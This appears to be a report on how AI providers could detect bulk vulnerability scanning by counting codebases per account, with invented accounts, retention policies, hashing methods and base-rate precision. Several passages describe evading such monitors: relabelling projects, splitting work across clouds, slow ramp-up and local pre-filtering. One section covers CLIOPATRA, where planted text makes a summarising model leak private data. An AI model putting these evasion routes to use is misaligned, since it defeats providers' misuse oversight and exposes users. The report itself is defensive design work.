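The closest published match to account C's pace is a scan by the Apache Software Foundation, a respected charity that looks after several hundred open-source projects. In August 2026, it scanned 230 of its repositories in three days with Claude Mythos 5, or about 77 a day, compared with 60 for account C. According to *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, the team ran parallel sessions of Claude Code with a standard set of tools and "a series of simple prompts". A provider that looked only at the number of codebases, the speed and the wording of the prompts would have had good reason to flag the scan.

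Other features would have helped to clear it. All 230 repositories belong to one organisation, though many do not depend on each other. A check for dependencies would miss that, so a provider should also check whether the codebases share an owner. Before the scans, 75 of the foundation's project committees, responsible for more than 180 repositories, had signed up to write threat models. A threat model describes which parts of the software matter most, whom it trusts and which problems fall outside its scope. The agent worked from these, which cut the cost of a scan by about a fifth. An outsider is unlikely to have 75 threat models that the projects' own committees have worked on, though they could write their own.

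Scans like this will probably become common. Anthropic sells a product, Claude Security, that scans code its customers own and returns findings without giving them direct access to Mythos. CyberScoop quotes Anthropic as expecting AI to scan "a significant share of the world's code" in the near future. If that happens, more accounts with high counts will belong to people checking their own software. Outside firms will do some of this work for customers, and providers will need proof that the customer approved it.

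### Anthropic's own scanning of open source

AI companies also scan other people's software. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had helped them find more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source projects. They gave the model a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with the projects' latest code and standard analysis tools, but no special instructions on how to use the tools.

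The team focused on memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not, because a crash makes such a flaw fairly easy to confirm. Claude then criticised, merged and ranked the crashes. Human researchers validated each flaw before reporting it and wrote the first round of patches by hand.

Claude can study a single project closely. In Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files, it first tried fuzzing, which means feeding the program large amounts of random input to make it crash. When fuzzing and then reading the code both failed, it searched the history of changes, found an earlier security fix and looked for other places that needed the same fix. It found one and built a file that crashed the program. An attacker would take the same steps, so activity within a single codebase does not show whether the user is an attacker.

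By October 2026, scanning had produced far more candidate vulnerabilities than people could check. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports over 29,000 in six months, of which its reviewers had checked about 6,000. To address this, the new service, OSS Scanner, sends reports without human review directly to maintainers who agree to receive them this way. The scans are free, and Anthropic repeats them periodically.

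Maintainers enrol by submitting a short file to a public repository. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Launches Free AI Vulnerability Scanner for Open-Source Projects* (2026), the file links to the code and gives a contact address and the location of build instructions, so that the agent can work without internet access. The file is a public record that the maintainers asked for the scan, which is stronger evidence of permission than most researchers can offer. However, the maintainers' consent covers only the delivery of unreviewed reports. Anthropic regularly scans open-source software anyway and reports what its reviewers confirm, according to its *OSS Scanner* page. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* requires authorisation for research on closed-source software but mentions no such condition for open source. A lack of permission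 therefore does not distinguish an attacker from an honest researcher when the code is open source.

The early results also had a far lower share of false findings than Trend Micro's. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that penetration testers checked 97 high and critical findings from 48 projects. They judged 85 fit to disclose and 11 genuine but already known or duplicated, and rejected one. Trend Micro's 4% is not directly comparable, because the software was different and the testers saw only findings that the scanner had rated as serious. Still, the results suggest that someone who bulk-scans with one of the strongest models no longer has to sort through thousands of false reports, which makes account C more dangerous than it would have been a year earlier.

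### Why usage alone cannot separate C from D

The table sets the four invented accounts side by side.

| Over seven days | A: dependency audit | B: one project | C: bulk scan, no reports | D: security firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codebases opened | 420 | 13 | 420 | 420 |
| Dependency share | 98% | 100% | At most 2% | At most 2% |
| Source of the list of codebases | The project's lock file | The project itself | A list from elsewhere | A list from elsewhere |
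| Prompts | Vary with the dependency | Change as the work goes on | The same each time | The same each time |
| Returns to the same files | Often, in the main project | Constantly | Rarely | Rarely |
| Edits and tests | Version updates, then the project's tests | Many | No changes to the projects | No changes to the projects |
| Reports to maintainers | If it finds something new | Seldom relevant | None | Yes, outside the tool |

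The number of codebases alone separates B from C. A and C both opened 420, but the dependency share separates them. The other usage rows support these two measures and would matter most in awkward cases, such as the consultant with ten clients.

Accounts C and D differ only in the last row, so any rule that uses only the other rows will flag both or neither. A lower limit, a more sophisticated formula or better measurement of usage would not separate them, because the firm sends its reports outside the tool.

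Even a provider that could see every report to a maintainer would have trouble telling legitimate research from an attack after seven days. As of 2 November 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them, about 13%, although it employs six outside firms to check them. TrendAI has more than 3,000 findings waiting for review. A careful firm might report nothing in its first week, and would then look just like account C. The provider could wait a few months to see whether advisories appear for the projects an account scanned, but an attacker could use the flaws in the meantime.

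A draft report or proposed patch in a session might hint at legitimate work, but both are easy to produce. Anthropic has published example code, listed on the software index ecosyste.ms, for the whole sequence from finding a flaw to reporting and patching it. An attacker can therefore run the same steps as a security firm and never send the reports. Two accounts with matching prompts may also be unrelated, since both could have copied the public example.

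A firm can leave better evidence outside the tool. Anthropic publishes a hash for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. The hash is a string of characters computed from the flaw's details that does not reveal them. Once the details are public, anyone can check that they match the hash. If a security firm did the same, a provider could later confirm that the firm had recorded a flaw before disclosing it. But the firm would choose which flaws to list. An attacker could report 15 minor flaws, keep the five most useful ones secret, and look like account D to outsiders.

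## Recording and counting the codebases an account works on

The figures for accounts A to D assume that the provider knows which codebases each account opened. In practice, the provider has to infer this from the traffic between the user's machine and the model, and that traffic has no reliable project label.

### What the provider receives

When account C's agent opens a file in a booking system, such as src/auth/login.py, the provider receives the file's path and text, along with the user's prompt, the time of each request and the account it came from. The file paths and contents are the most useful for counting codebases, because they show what the agent opened, regardless of what the user wrote in the prompt.

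Anthropic's *Data usage* describes a second, smaller stream of data from Claude Code, called telemetry, which measures how the program is running, including delays and usage patterns. Anthropic states that telemetry contains no code or file paths. Rakutko examined a decompiled copy of the program in *How Claude Code tracks your coding sessions* and found that it sends hashes of the repository's address and of each file's path and contents. The same input always gives the same hash, so Anthropic could link all sessions on one repository without receiving its address. This is one outsider's reading of the program, and Rakutko does not report that Anthropic uses the hashes to look for misuse.

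Telemetry would be a weak basis for monitoring because a user can turn it off with one setting, and it is usually off by default when Claude Code runs through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Claude Code still has to send file contents to the model, which can't do the work without them.

The provider learns more when the agent runs on the provider's own machines. Claude Code on the web copies the user's repository to a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, so Anthropic knows which repository the session started from.

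A provider can count codebases only as far back as its records go. Anthropic keeps Claude Code data for five years for consumers who let it train on their data, and for 30 days for other consumers and commercial customers. If its systems flag a consumer's session as a policy violation, Anthropic may keep the text for two years and the safety scores for seven. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts, responses and classifier outputs, for up to 30 days by default. An operator who spreads 400 codebases evenly over a year opens only about 33 in any 30 days, so a provider that deletes content after 30 days would have to keep some form of count to see the yearly total.

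### Where the provider sees less

The provider can't see code that stays on the user's machine. If account C's operator runs an ordinary search program over 400 downloaded projects and shows the agent only the 30 most promising lines, which come from 25 of the projects, the provider can count at most 25 codebases.

Zero data retention removes the stored record, although Anthropic may keep a Claude Code session for up to two years if it flags the session for a policy violation. This exception does little to help detect bulk scanning, because a single session would have to trigger the flag, and each of account C's sessions looks ordinary on its own.

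Customers can also reach the same model through several companies. Anthropic requires data retention for its Covered Models on every platform, but Amazon keeps the data from Bedrock and Google keeps the data from its Agent Platform. If an operator divided 420 codebases equally among those two clouds and Anthropic's own service, each company would see only 140. Coding tools made by other companies can cause the opposite problem by sending all their customers' requests through one account. The model provider then sees thousands of codebases in that account and cannot tell which user each one belongs to unless the tool passes on some identifier.

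Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted security professionals models with fewer blocks, has stricter rules. As of October 2026, Anthropic requires data retention in the programme so that it can monitor for harmful use, and by default it also requires human review of automated safety flags. Bedrock does not yet support that review, so the programme is open there only to organisations that already have an exemption from data retention, and these may use it with zero data retention. Some organisations with the widest security access therefore leave the least data about their use. Anthropic has checked who they are, but a thief using an employee's stolen login could still scan many codebases without the scans being counted.

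Anthropic plans to close this gap with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system due to reach customers in phases from autumn 2026. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the customer can store the activity data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials, and send any flags to the customer's staff for review. This should work well against a thief or a rogue employee, but less well if the customer's management ordered the scan, because the flags would go to the people responsible.

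### Deciding that two sessions concern the same codebase

Most software projects use Git, a program that records changes to a set of files. A copy of a Git repository normally stores the address it came from, and agents often run commands that print this address. The same repository can have one address for web access and another for secure login, so the provider has to convert addresses to a standard form before counting repositories. The project's manifest also contains a name, but many unrelated projects share names like "my-app".

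Commit identifiers are harder to confuse. A commit is a saved set of changes, and Git computes its identifier from the files, the author, the date and the identifier of the commit before it. Two copies of a codebase that contain the same commit therefore share all the history leading up to it, and copies of one project normally share its first commit. The provider sees these identifiers only if the agent displays the history. Someone who downloads a project as a plain archive gets no history.

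File contents are available in nearly every session. The provider can compute a hash of each file as a fingerprint and compare the two sets. If X and Y are the sets of fingerprints from two copies, their resemblance is the number of fingerprints in both sets divided by the number in either:

resemblance = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

Suppose two copies of a codebase each have 100 files, and 92 of those files are identical in both. Together they contain 108 different files, so their resemblance is 92/108, or 0.85. Containment, the share of one copy's files that also occur in the other, is 92/100, or 0.92. Andrei Broder developed both measures for web documents, and *MatchCode*, a project for tracing copied and AI-generated code, cites that work.

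At least one coding tool, Cursor, already matches codebases in this way. It compares file hashes to avoid building a new search index for every member of a team. The Decoder's *Cursor slashes codebase indexing from four hours to 21 seconds* reports that copies of one codebase within a team are 92% identical on average. Bito explains that when a developer first opens a codebase, Cursor computes a single hash that summarises all its files and looks for an existing index that is similar enough. A provider could use the same method to count codebases.

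A model provider has a harder task than Cursor because it receives only the files the agent opens. Two sessions on one project may have no files in common, which makes their resemblance zero. For public code, the provider could keep an index of known projects and check which one contains the files from each session. Private code would not be in the index, so the provider would need an address or a commit to connect the sessions.

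The methods produce different errors. The table shows how many codebases each method would count in five invented cases, assuming the provider sees all the information that method needs.

| Case | Sensible count | Folder path | Repository address | Manifest name | First commit | File contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A project and a recent fork of it | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An application with 50 libraries copied into it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 51 | 1 | Up to 51 |
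| One company's repository with 30 products | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 1 | Up to 30 |
| One project before and after its folder changes name | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 400 unrelated projects that a user relabels with one address | 400 | 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

A fork is a copy of a repository that someone develops separately under a new address. Developers often fork a project just to propose a change, so counting by address counts one codebase as two. But after years of separate work, a fork may be a different program from the original, even though both have the same first commit.

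Copied dependencies cause two kinds of error when the provider counts codebases by file contents. One application can look like 51 codebases, and two unrelated applications can look alike because both contain the same popular library. The provider can reduce both errors by skipping the folders where package managers put downloads and giving less weight to files that occur in thousands of projects.

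Large companies sometimes keep all their products in one repository. For spotting bulk scans, it is better to count such a repository as one codebase, since the products have one owner. But an operator could also put 400 downloaded projects into a single new repository. The provider would then see one repository address and one first commit, but manifests and licences naming hundreds of different authors.

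Renaming a folder is harmless but breaks any count based on paths. The relabelling in the last row is more serious, because it takes one short command per project and shrinks the count from 400 to 1. Operators who want to hide have a reason to make different projects look the same, and they can change an address or a name far more easily than they can make the code similar. A provider should therefore be suspicious when sessions under one address contain files with nothing in common. Differences in content alone prove little, because two legitimate sessions may have opened different parts of the same project.

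The provider also has to decide how much of a codebase an agent must receive before that codebase counts. A package name in a lock file should not be enough, but a single line of code perhaps should be if the agent asked for it while searching for flaws. The provider could keep one total for codebases the agent accessed at all and another for those it read at length.

### Measuring the four accounts

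Breadth is 420 for accounts A, C and D and 13 for account B. It should be counted over a rolling period. If the count restarted every Monday, an operator could scan 210 codebases on Sunday and another 210 on Monday, and the count would never exceed 210.

Depth is the amount of work on each codebase, and tool calls are one way to measure it. Suppose account A's agent makes 900 calls on the main project and 12 on each of the other 419 codebases. Account B's agent makes 1,400 calls on its project and 5 on each of the 12 dependencies. The agents for accounts C and D make 40 calls on every codebase. The median depth across each account's codebases is then 12 for A, 5 for B and 40 for C and D.

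Account B does by far the deepest work on any one codebase, but it has the lowest median depth because 12 of its 13 codebases are dependencies that it barely opened. Median depth should be reported with a second measure, such as the share of all tool calls that went to the busiest codebase. That share is 0.96 for B (1,400 of 1,460 calls) and about 0.002 for C (40 of 16,800). The median is more useful for an operation like GTG-10007, the espionage group that probably did a great deal of work on nearly every product it opened.

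To calculate dependency share, the provider counts each project the account opened together with any of its dependencies that the account also opened, then divides the largest count by the breadth. The share is 410/420 (0.98) for A, 13/13 (1) for B, and at most 9/420 (0.02) for C and D. The measure is not very informative when breadth is small, since an account with two unrelated codebases scores 0.5.

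The consultant, who audits 42 codebases for each of ten clients, scores only 0.10. To treat that case more fairly, the provider can vary the measure and count the fewest projects, each taken with its dependencies, that together cover 90% of the account's codebases. For 420 codebases, that means covering 378. Account A needs one project, the consultant nine, and account C at least 370.

A simple measure of prompt similarity is the share of codebases for which the account used its most common instruction, ignoring project names and small changes in wording. Exact text matching would miss paraphrases. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes an Anthropic system that groups conversations by meaning, which caught coordinated abuse in formats that would have evaded simpler matching. Agents complicate this measure because Account C could send a single prompt telling the agent to work through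 a folder of 420 projects. The provider would then have to compare what the agent did in each project, or the instructions it gave to any helper agents.

The share of security questions is the fraction of prompts that ask for flaws or secrets. A classifier has to label these prompts, and it mislabels some. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers were wrongly flagging harmless programming questions related to security or networking.

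The values for depth, prompts and security questions in the table are invented, like the accounts.

| Measure over seven days | A: dependency audit | B: one project | C: bulk scan, no reports | D: security firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 420 | 13 | 420 | 420 |
| Median depth, in tool calls | 12 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Share of calls on the busiest codebase | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Dependency share | 0.98 | 1 | At most 0.02 | At most 0.02 |
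| Projects needed to cover 90% of codebases | 1 | 1 | At least 370 | At least 370 |
| Prompt similarity | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of security questions | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |

The share of security questions separates B from the rest but hardly separates A from C, because a dependency audit is also security work. Dependency share separates A from C, but it is the measure most prone to identification errors, because the provider must match package names in a lock file to the repositories the agent opened.

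### Counting without keeping project names

A provider could count the projects an account works on without storing their names by replacing each repository address with a hash and counting the different hashes. But an ordinary hash gives little protection for public projects. Anyone who obtained the stored hashes could recover the names by hashing a list of public repository addresses and looking for matches. Khosravani and Mockus surveyed more than 180 million repositories, and a computer can hash a list of that length within minutes.

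A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret key, without which an outsider cannot compute the hashes to compare. The provider still can, so protection against its own staff depends on who holds the key and what they may use it for. Rakutko describes the repository hash in Claude Code as a shortened standard hash and mentions no key. If that is right, Anthropic could work out which public repositories the hashes stand for, but it would have to guess the address of a private one.

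The choice of key also determines what the provider can compare. If each account has its own key, the provider can count the codebases an account opens but cannot tell whether two accounts opened the same ones. This improves privacy but makes it harder to find an operator who uses several accounts. If the provider changes the keys every month and destroys the old ones, nobody can connect one month's hashes with the next month's, so a scan spread over several months is harder to detect.

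Approximate distinct counting can require very little storage. One method converts each codebase's keyed hash into a number between 0 and 1. The numbers are spread evenly, so the more codebases there are, the closer the smallest numbers lie to zero. The provider keeps only the k smallest numbers. If the largest of these is x, the estimated total is (k − 1)/x. With k = 64 and x = 0.15, the estimate is 63/0.15, or 420. The typical error is about 13%. Opening the same codebase again does not change the estimate because it produces the same number.

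These short lists are also easy to combine. Account B opens the same 13 codebases every week. If the provider adds four weekly counts, it gets 52, but if it merges the weekly lists and removes duplicates, it gets the correct total of 13. The count is exact when there are fewer than 64 codebases, because the list then contains all of them.

A provider hardly needs approximate counting for most accounts. At eight bytes per hash, a full list of 420 hashes takes about 3,400 bytes. Approximate counting saves more in an extreme case such as the 1.8 million Android apps, where a full list would take over 14 million bytes and the short list takes 512.

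A count of codebases doesn't show how they are related. The provider could compute dependency share while the agent is running and the lock file is available, then store the result and discard the file. But it would have to choose its measures in advance, because investigators who later thought of a better one could not apply it to discarded code.

### How Datadog found bulk enumeration on GitHub

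Each request to a code host such as GitHub names the repository, so the host does not have to infer which one the user wants. *Coordinated GitHub API enumeration and access token abuse* (2026) describes how Datadog, which sells monitoring software, used such records to track several overlapping campaigns in which automated tools listed companies' repositories and staff accounts. Most requests were for public data and succeeded, so they looked like normal use. The worrying part was that the accounts moved through many companies' repositories together.

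Since October 2025, Datadog has confirmed more than 50 "ghost" accounts in this activity. The accounts had sat unused since their creation two to five years earlier, which made them look more trustworthy than new ones. Each typically worked across many organisations for one to three weeks and then stopped. Most of the requests went to GitHub's GraphQL interface, where one query can return information about many repositories.

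In another campaign, around the turn of the year, attackers used stolen access tokens to send requests from dozens of real users' accounts to one organisation within a few minutes. They tried to reach its private repositories but failed. In a separate case, a tool called repo-dumper copied material from a private repository, using two accounts that Datadog already knew from earlier failed attempts.

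Datadog recommends checking the requesting program's self-reported name, the type of access token, the network the request comes from and the action it attempts. It publishes searches for successful requests, copies and downloads involving private repositories, but these set no limit on the number of repositories. Datadog warns that companies increasingly build their own tools with AI, some with names similar to the attackers' tools, so defenders need to know what is normal for their organisation.

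Some of this carries over to AI coding accounts. A provider could look for an old, quiet account that suddenly opens hundreds of codebases, or for many such accounts using the same unusual program. Datadog's strongest evidence, attempts to enter private repositories, is less useful here. Such an attempt is suspicious in itself, but account C reads public code that anyone may download, and the AI provider often cannot tell whether a repository is private. The campaigns also consisted mainly of listing repositories and people, a step before reading code. GitHub can see that someone copied 400 projects but not that they then asked an agent to find flaws in them, while the AI provider can see the request but not the copying.

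### The privacy objection

Source code can contain trade secrets, details of security systems and customers' data, so companies object that a provider cannot monitor their coding without keeping material the companies have promised to protect. Banks and law firms also work under rules about who may see certain information. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's 30-day retention rule overrode the zero-retention agreements that businesses had negotiated. Anthropic expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to a company risk report quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

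Forrester adds that the 30-day period matches one in a White House order on sharing new models with the government, and says this makes safety monitoring and government access "adjacent concepts". The match is weak evidence of a connection, since the order concerns models before their release, not customers' data. Theft is a stronger worry, because the stored outputs of account D would describe unreported flaws in many of its 420 projects. Anyone who stole them would have the private stock of zero-days that the provider was trying to keep from attackers.

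As a first safeguard, Anthropic by default bars all its staff from reading the conversations it retains for Covered Models. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records every access. These rules make casual snooping less likely, but the code is still stored on a system the customer doesn't control.

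A provider can also count codebases without keeping their code. Anthropic argues for keeping full records because some misuse shows only across many requests. That argument is persuasive for unknown kinds of misuse, but weaker for breadth, because a provider can update the count after each session using only a keyed hash. However, once an account is flagged, a reviewer cannot tell from the count whether the 420 codebases belong to a client or what the agent was looking for, and the customer may be the only one who still has the records.

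OpenAI's approach leaves the records with the customer or encrypts them with the customer's key. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the full details and can share them in an appeal. By November, OpenAI's documentation listed the system as an option for customers with zero data retention, who must set up their own storage. Unlike the flags Anthropic describes for its enterprise safeguards, these alerts also go to the provider, which can act even if the customer's management is behind the scan. However, the provider would have very little information to act on, since an alert for vulnerability research could describe account C or D equally well.

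Anthropic's Clio, from 2024, instead tried to make summaries safe to read. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system then groups similar summaries, discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and has a model describe each remaining group. A final model removes descriptions that still contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues checked a run on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final output. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

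This version would never reveal account C, because it discards any group that comes from a single account. For safety work, Anthropic uses a different version without the minimum group sizes and final check that keep individual accounts out of the research results. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that authorised staff can trace the safety version's results to individual accounts. The safety version reduces how much raw text people need to read, and it has found abuse that was invisible in single conversations, including a network of accounts that all requested search-engine keywords on one topic.

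Anthropic has since renamed the research system Anthropic Insights and opened it to outsiders in a pilot, in which three research groups each studied grouped results from roughly 250,000 conversations. One of them, METR, studied Claude Code. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that privacy testers at Imperial College London could not identify any users, but connected one group of conversations to a popular open-source project because the description contained phrases specific to that project. Anthropic does not consider this a breach, since it exposed no person or organisation, and plans to require more users per group. The result still shows that a summary of coding conversations can identify a project even if it contains no names.

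Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a local copy of Clio by planting conversations designed to be grouped with a target's. The planted text instructed the summarising model to reveal the target's details. With invented medical chats, and knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases and were almost never wrong when they did. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical on the real system, because the attacker would not know the sampling period in advance and few planted chats would be randomly selected. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and the people around them may know more about a study than Anthropic assumes. The attacker must see the summaries, so the attack threatens published research more than an internal count of codebases.

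Unlike Clio, the system URANIA offers a mathematical guarantee of privacy. Such guarantees generally ensure that one person's data can barely change the output. If a provider applied such a guarantee to whole accounts, the results could not single out account C, but they could still show roughly how many accounts open more than 400 codebases in a week. Anyone setting a threshold would need that figure, and no provider has published it.

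## Setting a threshold when misuse is rare

A provider that knew how many accounts open more than 400 codebases in a week would still have to decide how many codebases are too many. *Living Off the LLM* (2025) recommends alerts for excessive requests to generate code and for unusual access times or volumes, but the provider has to choose what to compare a count with before it can judge whether the count is unusual. It then sets a threshold and flags accounts above it for further checks. A flag is not a finding of misuse.

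### Unusual compared with what

The simplest rule is a fixed limit, such as 100 codebases in seven days. Los Alamos National Laboratory built an early system that worked in a similar way for its own network. It summarised each user's week in a profile and compared the profile with rules written by experts, as Hochberg, Jackson and colleagues describe in *NADIR*.

A fixed limit of 100 codebases a week is easy to explain, and attackers can't move it. But an operator who stays just below it can still open more than 5,000 codebases a year. The limit also goes out of date as agents let everyone work on more code. Suppose 2,000 honest accounts exceed the limit, and each doubling of the limit would cut that number to a quarter, which is plausible for heavily skewed usage. If agents then double everyone's volume, 8,000 honest accounts will exceed the same limit.

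A percentile threshold adjusts to such growth. If the provider flags the top 0.1% of 2,000,000 accounts each week, it gets 2,000 flags however active the accounts become, so it can match the threshold to the number of reviewers. When the security company CrowdStrike looked for intruders and others misusing its own security product, it similarly set the threshold by how many leads investigators could handle (Drew, Brautbar and colleagues, 2026, *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning*).

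The weakness of a percentile threshold is that it only ranks accounts against each other. It flags 2,000 accounts a week whether there is no misuse or 5,000 accounts are running bulk scans. An operator who scans 420 codebases may be in the top 0.1% this year but not next year, even though the scan is just as dangerous.

A common statistical rule instead flags anything more than three standard deviations above the average. This is unreliable for skewed data because a few huge values inflate the standard deviation. For the dependency counts in Arafat's sample of JavaScript projects, the limit would be 489. If codebases per account had the same average and spread, the rule would flag none of accounts A to D.

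Taking logarithms of the counts reduces the skew, but a bell curve fitted to the logarithms can still underestimate how many accounts have high counts. Suppose the median account opens 3 codebases a week and one standard deviation on the logarithmic scale is a factor of 3. A count of 420 is then 4.5 standard deviations above the median, and a bell curve would put only about seven of the 2,000,000 accounts that high. The real number could be in the thousands, because some accounts work differently from an ordinary developer's, such as a coding tool that sends all its customers' requests through one login. It is safer to count the accounts above each possible limit than to estimate their number from a curve.

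#### Similar accounts and the account's own past

The provider can also compare an account with its peers, since scanning 420 codebases in a week might be normal for a security firm but highly unusual for a student. SRI's NIDES, an early intrusion-detection system, modeled normal behavior for individual users, groups and the whole system.

How well this works depends on who assigns the groups. If users choose their own, account C's operator will claim to run a security firm. If the provider groups accounts by behaviour, it may put C among other accounts that scan hundreds of codebases, where C looks normal. A top-0.1% threshold also fails in small groups, because 0.1% of 40 accounts is less than one account.

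Comparing an account with its own past works best against a stolen login. A developer who has opened three codebases a week for a year and suddenly opens 420 stands out. The long-unused "ghost" accounts that Datadog found on GitHub would stand out too. Drew and colleagues apply the idea to browsers, among other things, giving a person who has only used Chrome a low familiarity score when they first use Firefox.

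But an account that has always run bulk scans matches its own past. An operator can also build up slowly. One who starts at 5 codebases a week and adds 15% every week passes 420 after 32 weeks without a sudden jump. Anomaly detection treats whatever is unusual for a user or computer as suspect. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson listed among its problems that an attacker can teach the system that illegitimate activity is ordinary.

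New accounts have no past at all. One remedy is to start from the peer group's average and give the account's own record more weight as it grows:

expected count = (n × own average + k × peer average) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of weeks on record, and k is the number of weeks of evidence the peer average counts for. The provider judges a new account entirely by its peers. With k = 4, the account's own record carries three-quarters of the weight after 12 weeks. If the account averages 60 codebases at that point and its peers average 4, the expected count is 46.

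The table applies each comparison to the four invented accounts, with an invented percentile cut-off of 100 codebases.

| Comparison | A: dependency audit | B: one project | C: bulk scan, no reports | D: security firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 100 | Flag | No flag | Flag | Flag |
| Top 0.1% of all accounts | Flag | No flag | Flag | Flag |
| Similar accounts | Flag, if few developers audit this thoroughly | No flag | Flag, unless it passes as a security firm | No flag |
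| Own past | Flag, if audits are rare | No flag | Flag at first, then none if the scans continue | No flag, if this is a normal week |

A sensible rule would combine several of these criteria. A rise from 1 codebase to 15 is a fifteenfold increase but hardly matters, so a comparison with past activity also needs a minimum count. An absolute ceiling would catch an operator who increases scanning slowly, but it would also flag account D.

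### Why most flags are wrong

The provider needs to know what proportion of its flags will be correct. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) found no public evaluations of the in-house monitoring at the main AI companies, so the following figures are invented.

Suppose 2,000,000 accounts are active in a week and 100 of them run bulk scans for misuse. The base rate, the share of accounts misusing the tool in this way, is 0.005%. The provider's breadth test flags 80% of the misusers and 0.1% of everyone else.

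| | Misusers | Honest accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 100 | 1,999,900 | 2,000,000 |
| Flagged | 80 | About 2,000 | About 2,080 |
| Not flagged | 20 | About 1,997,900 | About 1,997,920 |

Precision, the share of flagged accounts that belong to misusers, is 80/2,080, or about 3.8%. At 20 minutes per flag, reviewers need about 690 hours to find the 80 misusers. Running the test every week would require about 17 full-time reviewers.

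The general formula is

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

where b is the base rate, d the share of misusers the test detects, and f the share of honest accounts it flags. Because b is tiny, the false flags dominate the result. If the test detected all 100 misusers, precision would rise only to 4.8%. Cutting the false flags to 0.01% of honest accounts, with detection still at 80%, would raise it to 29%.

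But with a higher limit, the provider would also miss more misusers. Under the skew assumed earlier, it would have to raise the limit from 100 codebases to about 316 to cut false flags tenfold. Account C would still exceed that limit, but an operator who scanned 300 codebases a week would not, so detection would probably fall below 80%.

Nobody outside the providers knows the real base rate, and the providers may not know it either. The same test gives very different results as the number of misusers changes:

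| Misusers among 2,000,000 accounts | Base rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0005% | 8 | About 2,000 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 0.005% | 80 | About 2,000 | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 800 | About 2,000 | 29% |
| 20,000 | 1% | 16,000 | 1,980 | 89% |

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. In its example, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks. If attacks were ten times rarer, a defence that still stopped 90% of them could wrongly interrupt only 0.1% of harmless interactions to keep about the same precision.

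#### The argument from intrusion detection

Axelsson applied this reasoning to computer security. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a test result by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

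Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. At the same false-alarm rate but a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% of alarms would be real. If the detector raised 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson compared published results for existing systems, and several had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high.

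People also stop trusting an alarm that is usually wrong. Axelsson cites studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills, and concludes that most would have stopped trusting the alarm by the time half its alerts were false. In the invented example there are 25 false flags for every true one. A reviewer who has cleared 25 accounts in a row may well clear the next one out of habit, so the provider could miss some of the 80 misusers during review.

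### What recent monitors achieve

Published tests of AI monitoring usually contain a far higher share of misuse than real traffic. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial filter for harmful text, warns that precision on a balanced test set is a poor guide to how many wrong flags moderators will see when harm is rare. It therefore calculates precision for cases where 1%, 5% or 10% of the text is harmful. The lowest of these rates is still 200 times the invented base rate for bulk scanning.

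*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) makes a similar point and avoids one common score because it changes with the share of harmful examples. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work, and the paper reports how much misuse each monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10% of the harmless transcripts. That limit is reasonable for comparing monitors but much too loose for this purpose. If a provider flagged 10% of its honest accounts, reviewers would have nearly 200,000 to examine, and precision would be at most 0.05%.

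Their best monitors also have AUCs of 0.95 and 0.99 on the two kinds of attack tested. AUC is the probability that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen harmful example above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It doesn't depend on how common misuse is, so a monitor with a high AUC can still produce mostly false flags when misuse is rare.

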